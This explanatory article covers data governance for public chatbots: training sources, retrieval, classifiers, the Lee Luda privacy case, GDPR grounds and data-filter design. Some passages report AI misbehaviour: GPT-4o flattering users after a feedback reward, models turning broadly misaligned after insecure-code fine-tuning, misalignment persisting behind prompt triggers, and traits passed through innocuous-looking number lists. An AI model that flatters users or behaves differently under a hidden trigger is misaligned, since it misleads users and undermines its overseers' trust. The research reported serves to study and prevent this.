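# Data governance and release practices for public chatbots

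## How data shapes what a public chatbot says

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a language model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that a computer has adjusted until the model predicts text well. A company or research group opens a research chatbot to the public partly to study how it behaves and how people use it. Data governance means the decisions, checks and records that determine which data goes into such a system and who is responsible for it.

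In August 2022, for example, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) wrote in *BlenderBot 3* that the company did this because paying workers to write practice conversations does not scale, and those conversations may not resemble what ordinary users want. Meta released the model and the code and planned to publish the users' conversations too. The team knew that some users try to make chatbots misbehave, as they had with Tay, which Microsoft shut down in March 2016 for producing offensive language.

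### Where data enters

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. The largest version of BlenderBot 3 started from OPT-175B, which had been pretrained on roughly 180 billion tokens, including Reddit discussions. Four years later, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put that model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, at least 55 times as much. OpenAI drew on Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages collected by its own crawler, material from partners, users' conversations with products such as ChatGPT, text generated by its older models, and material that it and its vendors created for training.

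The developer makes most of these choices, but outsiders make a few. A website's owner can turn the crawler away with robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, and a ChatGPT user can opt out of having their conversations used for training. A team that builds on another team's base model (the model after pretraining), as the BlenderBot team did, chooses only which model to use and inherits whatever data the first team let in.

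Fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how the model answers, needs far less data than pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its OLMo models, so anyone can check the proportions. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo-2-32B-Instruct used 4,575 billion tokens in pretraining, 34 billion in a middle stage, and 1.6 billion in all later training, or roughly one token in 2,900 of the total. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order of fine-tuning. The model first trains on ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The developer decides what earns a high score. Hired workers supply many of the judgements; according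 to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model, they pick the best of several answers and try to provoke bad ones.

The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. It takes effect at once, without further training of the model, and the operator who writes it may be a different company from the one that built the model. A system prompt can reduce harmful replies. When Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests in seven languages, 94.67% of the replies were harmless without a system prompt, compared with 99.53% on the company's own site, which uses one. Refusals of acceptable requests rose from zero to 0.34%. Anthropic chose the test requests for their harmfulness, so these figures don't show the rates in everyday use. A system prompt can also supply facts. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced a passage from the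 Claude Opus 5 prompt about an export-control suspension that came after the model's training data ended.

Retrieval brings in text while the chatbot is answering. In BlenderBot 3, the model first determines whether a question needs a search and, if so, writes a query. An outside search engine returns documents, and the model copies out a relevant passage before composing the reply. The operator picks the search engine or feed, but other people write the pages, possibly as recently as an hour before the chatbot uses them.

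Many operators then pass the reply through an output classifier, a separate model that judges whether it is harmful. OpenAI uses classifiers as a layer between the refusals it trains into the model and the detection work it does afterwards. Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and whoever writes the labelling rules decides what counts as harm. The labels can also introduce bias. Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) warned in *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* that classifiers may learn to associate toxicity with the mere mention of a social group, or with African American English.

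The last source is stored conversations, which can affect later replies in two ways. First, the chatbot may use them as memory. If a user confirms to BlenderBot 3 that her cat is black, it stores the note "I have a black cat" in its long-term memory and may consult it later. Second, conversations can become training data for the next version. Meta planned to train on them in large batches rather than message by message, which leaves time to inspect a batch before the model learns from it. The operator decides what to keep and for how long, subject to any choices it gives users.

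### One offensive reply, five possible causes

Suppose a user of a chatbot on a social network asks about a street festival, and the reply insults the religious minority that holds it. An engineer can't tell from the wording where the insult came from. The engineer has to change one input at a time and repeat the question many times after each change, because the same question does not always get the same reply. If the insult appears in one of every 200 replies, 20 reruns in a row will be free of it nine times out of ten even if the engineer has fixed nothing. It takes about 600 reruns without the insult to be 95% sure that the rate has fallen.

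When a chatbot produces insults, the easiest cause to test is a retrieved post. If the insults stop once an engineer withholds the posts that the bot had fetched, the fix is to screen fetched text or narrow the sources. Cleaning the training data would not help, because the bot would still retrieve the next hostile post.

If a chatbot's offensive posts continue, an engineer can delete the system prompt line by line, as xAI did after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler on X in July 2025. The company blamed a few lines of instructions, which had also led the bot to echo hateful posts in the same thread, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Rewriting a prompt takes minutes, but it may not remove all the offensive content. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) thought that Grok's training had probably contributed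 too.

There is reason to suspect user feedback when a model behaves badly and its previous version did not, particularly if the user opened with a sneer and the bot joined in. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o with an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People tend to reward agreement, and the new version flattered users and fuelled their anger. OpenAI rolled back to the older version. Its early account was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, so removing the clicks alone might not have fixed it. The lasting fix is to change what the signal rewards, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

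Harmful fine-tuning examples are harder to catch, because they need not mention religion at all. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious or harmful answers 20% of the time, including praise of Nazi ideology. The original model gave none, and the same training on secure code had no comparable effect. Checking the examples for harmful content may not help. In the experiments in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, one model passed such behaviour to another through lists of numbers, even after the researchers had removed 34 numbers with ugly associations, such as 666.

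Repairing a model can take surprisingly little data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, took a model damaged by training on insecure code, fine-tuned it on 200 harmless examples, and could no longer measure the damage. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) presents evidence that after common repairs, the bad behaviour can still appear when a prompt contains a trigger. In its tests on GPT-4o, putting an ordinary question in a coding template produced more bad answers. An engineer should therefore retest with prompts that resemble the bad examples. All this evidence relies heavily on data that researchers made bad on purpose. With wrong answers that people had written naturally, Wang and colleagues saw broad damage only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

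The remaining source is the pretraining text, which is the likely one if the base model already completes similar exchanges with similar insults. With an open model, an engineer can search that text. Liu and colleagues built a tool that takes a reply and finds the stretches of it that appear word for word in OLMo's training data. It uses a sorted index of the whole collection, and a search takes about four and a half seconds. They warn that a match does not show that the text caused the reply. Often there are few matches. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to an OLMo model's moral judgements and found low overlap, most of it in the reasoning rather than the verdict. Deleting one offensive page will therefore rarely fix the problem. The developer has to either fine-tune the habit away or filter out a whole class of text and pretrain again, which is the slowest and most expensive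 of the five repairs.

One cause can also reinforce another, as happened when ChatGPT began mentioning goblins more and more from late 2025. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of the increase to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select and that had its own system prompt. Nerdy produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per reply in the rest of ChatGPT. An internet trend would have spread more evenly. The prompt explained only part of the increase. A reward signal for the Nerdy style had favoured creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The habit had also spread to replies without the Nerdy prompt, and goblins had got into the fine-tuning examples for a later model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the examples. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI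 added an instruction against goblins in its coding product.

### Three kinds of harmful reply

The festival insult is harmful in itself, but other replies are harmful only because of what the user has just said or needs. In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) distinguished three kinds of harmful reply.

- **Instigator effect:** the system produces the harm itself. Alana, a social chatbot, read out a news article with the line "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which is fine for adults and not for a five-year-old.
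- **Yea-sayer effect:** the system goes along with a user's harmful statement. A user told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, and got the reply "Heck women :(".
- **Impostor effect:** the system gives unsafe advice where the user needs an expert. A test subject told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks would be all right that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. The subject took this to mean that drinking was safe until ten, a mistake that could have been fatal.

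*SafetyKit* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) later widened the definition of the impostor effect to include any false impression of what the system is or can do, such as the impression that it is human.

Better training data helps most with the instigator effect. Dinan and colleagues cite a simple chatbot whose makers had filtered its training data with a partly automatic method. It said fewer offensive things but still responded badly to abuse. A reply such as "I agree with you!" is harmless after a remark about the weather and harmful after a racist one, so a check that looks only at the reply will pass it both times. Even people find agreement hard to judge. In a study that Dinan and colleagues report, annotators marked whether a reply agreed with the previous speaker, and their consistency was 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The scheme also excludes leaks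 of personal data, which were the complaint against the Korean chatbot Lee Luda.

### Counting a classifier's mistakes

For example, a classifier might check ten replies, four of them harmful, and flag three of the harmful replies and two of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful replies it flags, would be 3 out of 4, or 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless replies it flags, would be 2 out of 6, or 33%. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, would be 3 out of 5, or 60%. The same measures apply to a data filter, with documents in place of replies.

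Recall and the false positive rate each describe one group, the harmful or the harmless. Precision mixes the two groups, so it also depends on how common harm is. If *R* is recall, *F* the false positive rate and *p* the harmful share of all replies, then

precision = *Rp* / (*Rp* + *F*(1 − *p*)).

A much better classifier might have 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If it checks a million replies, of which one in a thousand is harmful, it catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful replies but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is about 8%, which means it stops about eleven harmless replies for every harmful one.

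Perfect recall would raise precision only to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. With its original error rates, the same classifier would be far more precise on user messages, where harm is common. Dinan and colleagues cite estimates that between 5% and 30% of user messages are abusive; at 10%, precision would be 91%. A developer who tests a classifier on a set that is half harmful and then uses it on live replies will get far more false alarms than the test suggested.

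How much that matters depends on what happens when a reply is flagged. If the flag only sends the reply to a slower and more careful check, 8% may be quite acceptable. If it blocks the reply, each mistake hurts users, and Bergman and colleagues count among the harms losing sound general medical advice of the sort that public health websites offer.

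## Choosing the training data

Developers choose training data months before an output classifier checks any replies, and the choice affects how many bad replies the classifier has to catch. Before using a source, a developer needs to know what people say there, who they are, what they agreed to, and how closely their writing matches the chatbot's intended use.

The collections are so large that it is hard to find out what people say in them. If one document in a thousand is abusive, a billion documents include a million abusive ones, but a developer who reads a hundred at random will probably see none. Some material is illegal even to store, which is why the allegation that xAI trained Grok on abuse images is so serious.

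Who wrote the training data matters because a model picks up the writers' assumptions along with their language. Reddit is a popular source of training data for chatbots because its users answer one another, but those users are not a cross-section of the public. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were under 30, so their threads are a poor guide to how a 70-year-old woman talks about her health.

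Posting something publicly does not mean agreeing to have it used to train a chatbot. Consent is a bigger problem with private messages, because every conversation has at least two authors, and the one who shares it with an app can't consent for the others.

Data that resembles a chatbot's intended use often comes with weaker consent. Private messages are the most lifelike conversations a developer could get, but they come with the weakest permission. Paid workers agree to exactly what the developer wants, but their conversations have the drawbacks that led the BlenderBot team to turn to the public.

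| Source | What people say there | Who they are | What they agreed to | Resemblance to a public chatbot's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Almost anything: news, advertising, personal details, abuse | Whoever publishes online, mostly in a few large languages | Usually nothing, though a site's owner can turn crawlers away | Low, because most pages are not conversations |
| Forum | Advice, jokes and arguments, with a tone that varies from board to board | Volunteers, often young and male | The forum's terms, which few users read | Fairly high, but regulars share customs that strangers don't |
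| Private messages | Everyday and intimate talk, with names and addresses | An app's users and everyone who wrote to them | Whatever the app's notice made clear; the other party often agreed to nothing | High in tone, but the writers were addressing someone they knew |
| Licensed text | Edited news, books and reference works | Mostly professional writers | The rights holder signs a contract; the people described in the text do not | Low in form, useful for facts |
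| Dialogues by paid workers | What the instructions call for | Hired workers | A contract for this purpose | High if the instructions anticipate what users will ask |
| Synthetic text | What the prompts call for, in an older model's habits | No direct human author | Nothing new; any gap in permission for the older model's data remains | Adjustable, but only as good as the older model |

Synthetic text raises the same four questions about the model that wrote it and the data used to train that model. The experiments with number lists showed that a model can pass on bad behaviour through text that looks harmless.

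### How far the source sets the behaviour

To train GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping those whose links had received at least three points from other users. The points were meant as a simple sign of quality, though they also depend on the tastes of the board where a link is shared. In 2020, Samuel Gehman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI audited that collection and an open imitation of it for a project called RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective, a classifier that scores text for toxicity, marked 4.3% of OpenAI's collection and 2.1% of the imitation as toxic. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had been shared on r/The_Donald, a board that Reddit had put behind a warning, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned.

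The team then gave GPT-2 and two other models the openings of 100,000 sentences found on the web to complete. All three produced toxic text within 100 attempts, even after harmless openings, according to *Garbage in, garbage out*, published by the Allen School, the researchers' own department. Suchin Gururangan, one of the team, said there that this could happen when highly toxic text made up just 4% of the training data. That figure describes one collection and doesn't establish a threshold, because the team did not train models on different shares of toxic text. Perspective also makes mistakes of the kind that Bergman and colleagues warned about. GPT-1, which OpenAI had trained on novels, produced toxic text as well, so leaving out the forums would not have fully solved the problem.

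Further training on non-toxic text reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The researchers therefore asked developers to choose their sources more carefully and to publish the original text and web addresses so that others could repeat the audit.

GPT-4chan is clearer evidence that the source of training data affects how a model writes, because its maker started with an existing model and added one source. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a YouTube channel, took GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and fine-tuned it on millions of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan known for racism and extremism. The fine-tuned model wrote like the board's users, including their slurs and conspiracy theories. In June 2022, Kilcher let it post on /pol/ without telling the board's users. It made about 15,000 posts in a day, and many users thought a person had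 written them.

Kilcher reported that this model beat GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. A developer who looked only at benchmark scores could have thought the model was an improvement, so developers need to read a model's replies as well.

Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The company restricted access to the model, then disabled it over concern about its potential harm. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning Kilcher's deployment of the bot. He had wanted to see how the model would do with real users, which is a normal aim for a research chatbot, but those users never agreed to take part.

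The case is extreme, since nearly all the added text came from one hostile board, /pol/. A developer who mixes a little of /pol/ into a much larger collection would probably see a weaker effect. Still, GPT-J's earlier training on a broad mixture of books, papers and web pages did not protect it from the effects of the added text.

### Lee Luda

Lee Luda (also written Iruda) was a Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, opened it to Facebook users on 23 December 2020. By early January it had more than 320,000 users, 85% of them teenagers, as Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*.

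Luda's training data came from two older Scatter Lab apps, Textat and Science of Love. People gave these apps their conversations from KakaoTalk, Korea's dominant messaging service, to have their relationships analyzed. Scatter Lab used about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users to train Luda's model. Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that the company had not first deleted or encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in them, Jo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*.

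Scatter Lab then used part of the same text again as a reply database, which explains much of what went wrong. The database held about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, and Luda answered by picking one of them. Users were therefore reading lines that real women had sent to someone else, often a boyfriend. Even a model that had memorised nothing could have exposed private details, because they were in the database.

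Scatter Lab based Luda's replies on adult couples' private conversations. This source suited the character but not the audience, which was mostly teenagers. Users traded methods for steering Luda into sexual conversations, and when one asked about lesbians, Luda replied that it hated them. Science of Love customers began to recognise what they thought were their own messages, and Choi described reports of exposed names and bank account numbers. Scatter Lab took the service offline within three weeks of its launch.

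The company first said that it had anonymised all the training data. As complaints came in, it admitted on 13 January 2021 that a sample on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, still contained some names that its automatic filter had missed. Cho reported in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* that the sample had about 1,700 sentences from 100 chat sessions. The Commission later counted 1,431 sentences, which included 22 first names, 34 locations and details of people's friendships and romantic relationships. The sentences had been public since October 2019, more than a year before Luda launched.

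Two days after the apology, Scatter Lab decided to discard both the reply database and the model once the investigations had finished. It kept the underlying messages, except those of users who asked for deletion, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. But about 300 users who were preparing to sue wanted the databases preserved because they might not be able to prove their losses without them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. A developer in this position should stop using the data at once and keep a sealed copy until the litigation ends.

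On 28 April 2021, the Commission found that Scatter Lab had committed eight violations. The company had used the messages for a purpose their owners could not have foreseen, collected data from children under 14 (200,000 of them, according to Verdict) without a guardian's consent, processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and failed to destroy the data of former members. The Commission issued corrective orders and imposed a fine of 55.5 million won and a further penalty of 47.8 million won. The total of 103.3 million won, then worth about $92,900, was 172 won (roughly 15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 users.

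The users' lawsuit produced much larger sums per person. On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to pay each affected plaintiff 100,000 to 400,000 won ($73 to about $290) in damages. If 300 plaintiffs had each received the maximum, the total would have been 120 million won, slightly more than the regulator's penalty. If all 600,000 users had sued and received the minimum, it would have been 60 billion won. Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that Scatter Lab had appealed, and the law firm Hogan Lovells lists the case as still under appeal.

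Scatter Lab now runs a character chatbot called zeta. In October 2026, after zeta had produced sexual conversations involving underage characters, the company announced that it would limit users aged 19 and under to three hours of use and 100,000 won in monthly spending. The three-hour limit is daily, according to Edaily's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* (2026).

### Legal grounds for training on personal data

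Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, including a name on a public web page. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer needs a legal ground for using it. For training, the realistic grounds are consent and legitimate interest. Special rules for research can relax some of the other requirements. Korean law has its own versions of these rules.

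Consent has to be specific enough for people to know what they are agreeing to. The privacy policies of Textat and Science of Love mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab at first maintained that this was legally sufficient, but the Commission disagreed. Nobody who logged in to have a relationship analysed could have guessed from those words that a chatbot would repeat their messages to strangers. The law firm Shin & Kim also warns companies against descriptions that are too abstract in its note on the decision, *개인정보보호위원회의 '이루다' 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021). An adequate notice would have named the chatbot and explained that it might reuse people's exact sentences.

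Consent works for an app with registered users but is hardly possible for a web crawl, because the developer cannot contact most of the people whose details it collects. Under the GDPR, people may also withdraw their consent later, and deleting a person's messages from a database is far easier than removing their effect on a trained model.

Developers who train on web pages usually rely on legitimate interest, a legal ground that does not require consent. A European developer must pass three tests to use it. It must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, such as building a chatbot that assists users. It must need the personal data for that purpose, so it fails if less data or anonymous data would do. Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest. This last test depends heavily on what those people could reasonably expect, so using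 a public blog post is easier to justify than using a message to a partner. A developer can strengthen its case by leaving out sensitive sites, filtering out personal details, and giving people time to object between collection and training.

The GDPR requires a justification beyond legitimate interest for using data about health, sex life or religion, and a web crawl will collect plenty of all three. Developers can also misjudge their legal basis, as Italy's privacy regulator argued in its case against OpenAI. A lawful basis for using personal data does not resolve copyright questions, so Shin & Kim advised companies to check both.

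The research exemption is narrower than it sounds. In Korea, a company may use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest, as The Asia Business Daily explained in *Court Orders "SKT Must Stop Using Pseudonymization for Personal Data"*. Pseudonymising data means deleting or replacing enough of it that nobody can identify the person without additional information. The GDPR also relaxes some rules for research, such as those on reusing data collected for another purpose, but the developer still needs a legal ground and must put safeguards in place.

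Scatter Lab argued in a Seoul court that it had pseudonymised the messages sufficiently and that training Luda was scientific research. The court rejected both arguments and found that the company had failed to obtain clear, meaningful consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court's Civil Division)*.

The Commission's findings from 2021 probably explain most of this. The exemption covers only pseudonymised data, and data that still contains names, phone numbers and addresses is not pseudonymised, even if the company calls it that. The research argument was also weak because, even if training a model can count as research, answering several hundred thousand customers from a database of private messages is running a service. The commercial motive alone probably did not rule out the exemption, because Shin & Kim read Korean law as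 allowing companies to use pseudonymised data to develop new services.

Another case made that route safer for companies that pseudonymise data properly. Five customers of the telecom company SK Telecom had demanded that it stop pseudonymising their data, and the Seoul High Court had ruled for them. On 18 July 2025, five weeks after the Luda ruling, the Supreme Court of Korea's *2024다210554 처리정지* (2025) overturned that decision and sent the case back. Lee (2025) reported in *South Korea's top court backs data pseudonymization in national push for AI* that the judges regarded pseudonymisation as a legitimate way to protect people. Open Net (2025), a Korean digital rights group, called the ruling illogical. The court had held that people have no right to stop pseudonymisation because it is not "processing", although the law's definition of processing includes storing, editing and using data.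 The objection has merit, because people who cannot stop the pseudonymising have little say over the research that follows. The ruling would not have helped Scatter Lab, however, because it had left names in its data.

### When the training was unlawful

A regulator may rule on a chatbot's training data long after the chatbot's release, and by then other companies may have built on the model. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, whether, among other things, those companies can keep using the model. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, the Board concluded that unlawful training can make it unlawful to use a deployed model but does not always do so, and that much depends on whether the model still contains personal data.

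Scatter Lab had claimed that its model could not leak anything because it stored only numbers. The Board did not accept that kind of argument as sufficient. It treated a model as anonymous only if there was an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through ordinary questions, using any means reasonably likely to be tried. This test is hard for a language model to pass. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, some with names and phone numbers, just by generating a lot of text and picking out the likely matches.

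If the developer fixes the problem and can show that the model is now anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, and the earlier breach does not make running it unlawful. The developer still needs a legal ground for processing any personal data that users type into the chatbot.

If a company trained a model unlawfully and now runs it, and the model still contains personal data, the regulator has to decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects the later use. For instance, if the company relies on legitimate interest to run the chatbot, the original breach may count against it when the regulator weighs that interest against people's rights.

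A company that runs a model developed by another company has to make its own appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The Board expects it to look at where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has already found a breach. The depth of the check depends on the risk to the people in the data. A startup that downloads an open model can't inspect 10 trillion tokens of training data, but it can read the developer's documentation and search for rulings, and it would have little excuse for doing neither.

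Besides imposing fines, regulators can restrict the use of the model or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided that the measure is proportionate. A developer that kept its sources separate and recorded which model versions used each one may be able to return to a version trained without the offending source instead of starting again.

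## Building a filter for the training data

Text from a lawful source can still contain insults, home addresses, links to abuse images or instructions for making weapons. To keep such material from the model, the developer builds a data filter, which is a rule or classifier that removes some documents before training. The developer decides what to remove, labels a sample by hand, chooses a method, sets a threshold, runs the filter, checks what it removed and records the settings.

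### Defining the target and labelling a sample

"Toxic text" is too vague for a filter. It might cover a court judgment that quotes a slur, a novel with a racist narrator, or two friends swearing at each other. The filter needs written rules that settle such cases and specify whether it deletes whole documents, masks a few digits, or works on single tokens, as in Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

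The team can test its rules by having several people label the same documents, but some disagreement will remain however the rules are worded. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language, all with a background in linguistics, whether web texts stereotyped its speakers. Their agreement score was −0.02, slightly worse than chance. A developer therefore should not train a filter on one person's labels.

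Estimating a filter's recall takes a lot of labelling when the target is rare. If one document in a thousand is hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten hazardous ones, too few to tell 95% recall from 80%. With 400 hazardous documents, the estimate would be accurate to within about two percentage points, but the team would have to label about 400,000 random documents to find that many.

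A team can manage with fewer labels if it labels a larger share of the documents that look suspicious and corrects for this afterwards. Reflection AI, a company that develops open models, did this for a filter that finds pages where text-recognition software got stuck repeating itself. It weighted each labelled page by the inverse of its chance of selection (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). For example, if a team labels one in ten suspicious documents and one in 10,000 of the rest, each hazardous document it finds among the rest counts as 10,000. Finding one more or one fewer by chance can then change the estimate a lot, so the sample of unsuspicious documents still has to be large.

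### Toxic, illegal, personal and dangerous text

Whether text is toxic depends on who is speaking and why, so the people who label it need to see the surrounding passage. A filter based on a list of slurs will flag a historian's quotation of a racist as well as the racist's original statement.

Illegal content needs a different approach, because companies in many countries cannot legally keep images of child sexual abuse, even to label them. The developer computes a short code, called a hash, from each file and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images that child-protection organisations maintain. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory used hashes to look for abuse images in LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links, and outside organisations confirmed over a thousand. Hash matching makes few mistakes but finds only images that someone has already reported.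 Finding new ones requires a classifier and people with legal authority to check its results. Whether other content is illegal depends on the country. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but lawful in the United States, so lawyers have to write that part of the definition.

Many personal details have a recognisable form. A program can find an email address by its pattern and check a card number by its last digit, but names are harder to find because many are also ordinary words. If a detail identifies a private person, the filter usually replaces it with a placeholder and keeps the document. The team should count details as well as documents, because a filter that catches each phone number with 95% probability, independently of the others, will remove all the numbers from a page with ten of them only 60% of the time.

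Developers can't rely on a quality filter to remove names. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that web documents a classifier rated as high quality contained more names than average, though fewer email addresses and phone numbers.

Dangerous technical knowledge is the hardest content to separate from harmless text, because a weapons manual and a vaccine leaflet share much of their vocabulary. A specialist has to judge whether a document would bring a reader significantly closer to a weapon.

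### Word lists and classifiers

A word list takes little compute and anyone can read it, but it is crude. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) aimed to remove nearly all negative portrayals of AI from a training collection, using a list of patterns and accepting many false positives. The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and the paper calls the method "likely unsuitable for production training runs".

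A classifier can take context into account, but it needs labelled examples and costs more to run. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared the F1 scores of six methods for finding information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model that the team fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the team used the smaller model instead.

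The team started with no labelled documents, so it had Claude write both the harmful and harmless ones for the test. Real web pages are messier than the ones Claude wrote, and this difference later caused problems.

### A billion documents

Suppose a collection holds 1 billion documents, of which 1 million are hazardous. A lightweight classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 950,000 hazardous documents and 9.99 million harmless ones, so its precision would be 8.7%.

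To avoid deleting so many harmless documents, the team runs the flagged ones through a slower, more accurate classifier, which has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on them. The team deletes only the documents that this second classifier also flags, of which 855,000 are hazardous and 499,500 are harmless. Precision is now 63%. But 145,000 hazardous documents stay in the training data, because the first classifier missed 50,000 and the second missed 95,000. The second classifier correctly cleared about 100 harmless documents for each hazardous one it missed.

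Working in stages also saves money. The careful classifier runs on only 1.1% of the collection, so it can cost about 90 times as much per document as the cheap one before the total cost doubles. Some teams start with a word list. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a list of biology terms that let about 92% of documents through without further checks.

The lightweight classifier scores each document and flags those that score above a threshold. The table shows what might happen if the team changed that threshold and left the careful classifier alone.

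| Cheap classifier's threshold | Its recall | Its false positive rate | Hazardous documents left in | Harmless documents deleted | Final precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 280,000 | 49,950 | 94% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 145,000 | 499,500 | 63% |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 109,000 | 2,497,500 | 26% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium removes about three more harmless documents for every extra hazardous one. Lowering it from medium to low removes about 56 more for every extra hazardous one, and the careful classifier has to process nearly five times as many documents.

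Whether 56 is too many depends on the harm. One more insult in a billion documents probably changes little, so a filter for toxic text can favour precision. A model may be able to learn how to make a weapon from a handful of documents, which is a reason to favour recall. *DETER* (2026), an experiment that used medical text as the unwanted subject, favoured recall. The threshold with the best F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in the collection. *DETER* instead used a threshold that removed 99% of the medical documents at a precision of 0.45, which meant losing a fifth of all the training text. It cites a finding by Rathi and Radford that even a weak classifier can filter effectively this way, given enough computing power for training, but that the model then performs somewhat worse on everything.

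For personal details a low threshold is cheaper, since a false positive only masks a few harmless characters.

The least reliable number in the worked example is the careful classifier's 5% false positive rate. The harmless documents that reach this classifier already looked hazardous, so a rate measured on ordinary pages will be too low. If the true rate were 30%, the team would delete 3 million harmless documents and precision would fall to 22%.

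Anthropic's experiment went wrong at this stage, when Chen and colleagues added Sonnet as a second check behind the small classifier. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on a test of weapons knowledge than a model trained on unfiltered data. Sonnet had scored highest of all the methods on documents written by Claude, but the team suspects that real documents were too different from those. It dropped the second check and used the small classifier alone. Developers should therefore test a careful classifier on real documents that the small one has flagged before relying on it.

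### Reading what the filter removed

The team should read a random sample of the documents it plans to delete before deleting them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited 975 documents that a safety classifier had rated as severely harmful. Only 2.7% of them (about 26) were severely harmful, and 61% were harmless. Typical mistakes included chemical safety data sheets, source code and records of who owns a web address. The paper used the ratings to decide which documents to annotate with comments, so the mistakes did little harm, but a developer who deleted the documents would have lost the safety data sheets.

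*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the best-known audit of this kind, changed how people think about word lists. It studied C4, a cleaned copy of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot on which Google had trained its T5 model. One cleaning step deleted every page that contained any word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" words, first compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. The step removed 30 million of 395 million pages, which was 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, probably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

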